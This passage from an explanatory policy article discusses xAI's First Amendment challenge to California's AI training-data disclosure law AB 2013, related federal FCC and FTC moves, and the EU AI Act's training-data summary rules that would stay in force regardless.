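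A federal disclosure standard would also be compelled speech. If the courts adopted xAI's reading of the First Amendment, they could strike down the FCC's standard along with the state laws it was meant to replace. The administration therefore has some reason not to want a broad ruling for xAI.

The FTC's effort matters less here. Its proposed policy statement, which was open for comment until 31 July 2026, addresses state laws that require companies to alter their models' truthful outputs (Arnold & Porter, 2026), but AB 2013 has no such requirement.

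### Europe's summaries would continue

No American ruling would affect the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

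The European form is more specific than AB 2013 about sources. Developers are supposed to list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. None of California's twelve topics clearly requires this.

If xAI won its injunction, Californians could still read its European summaries online. They would lose summaries from developers that don't offer general-purpose models in Europe, including many small companies that fine-tune someone else's model for American customers. They could also lose the legal basis for demanding more detail from xAI in California, which is probably what the company cares about most.
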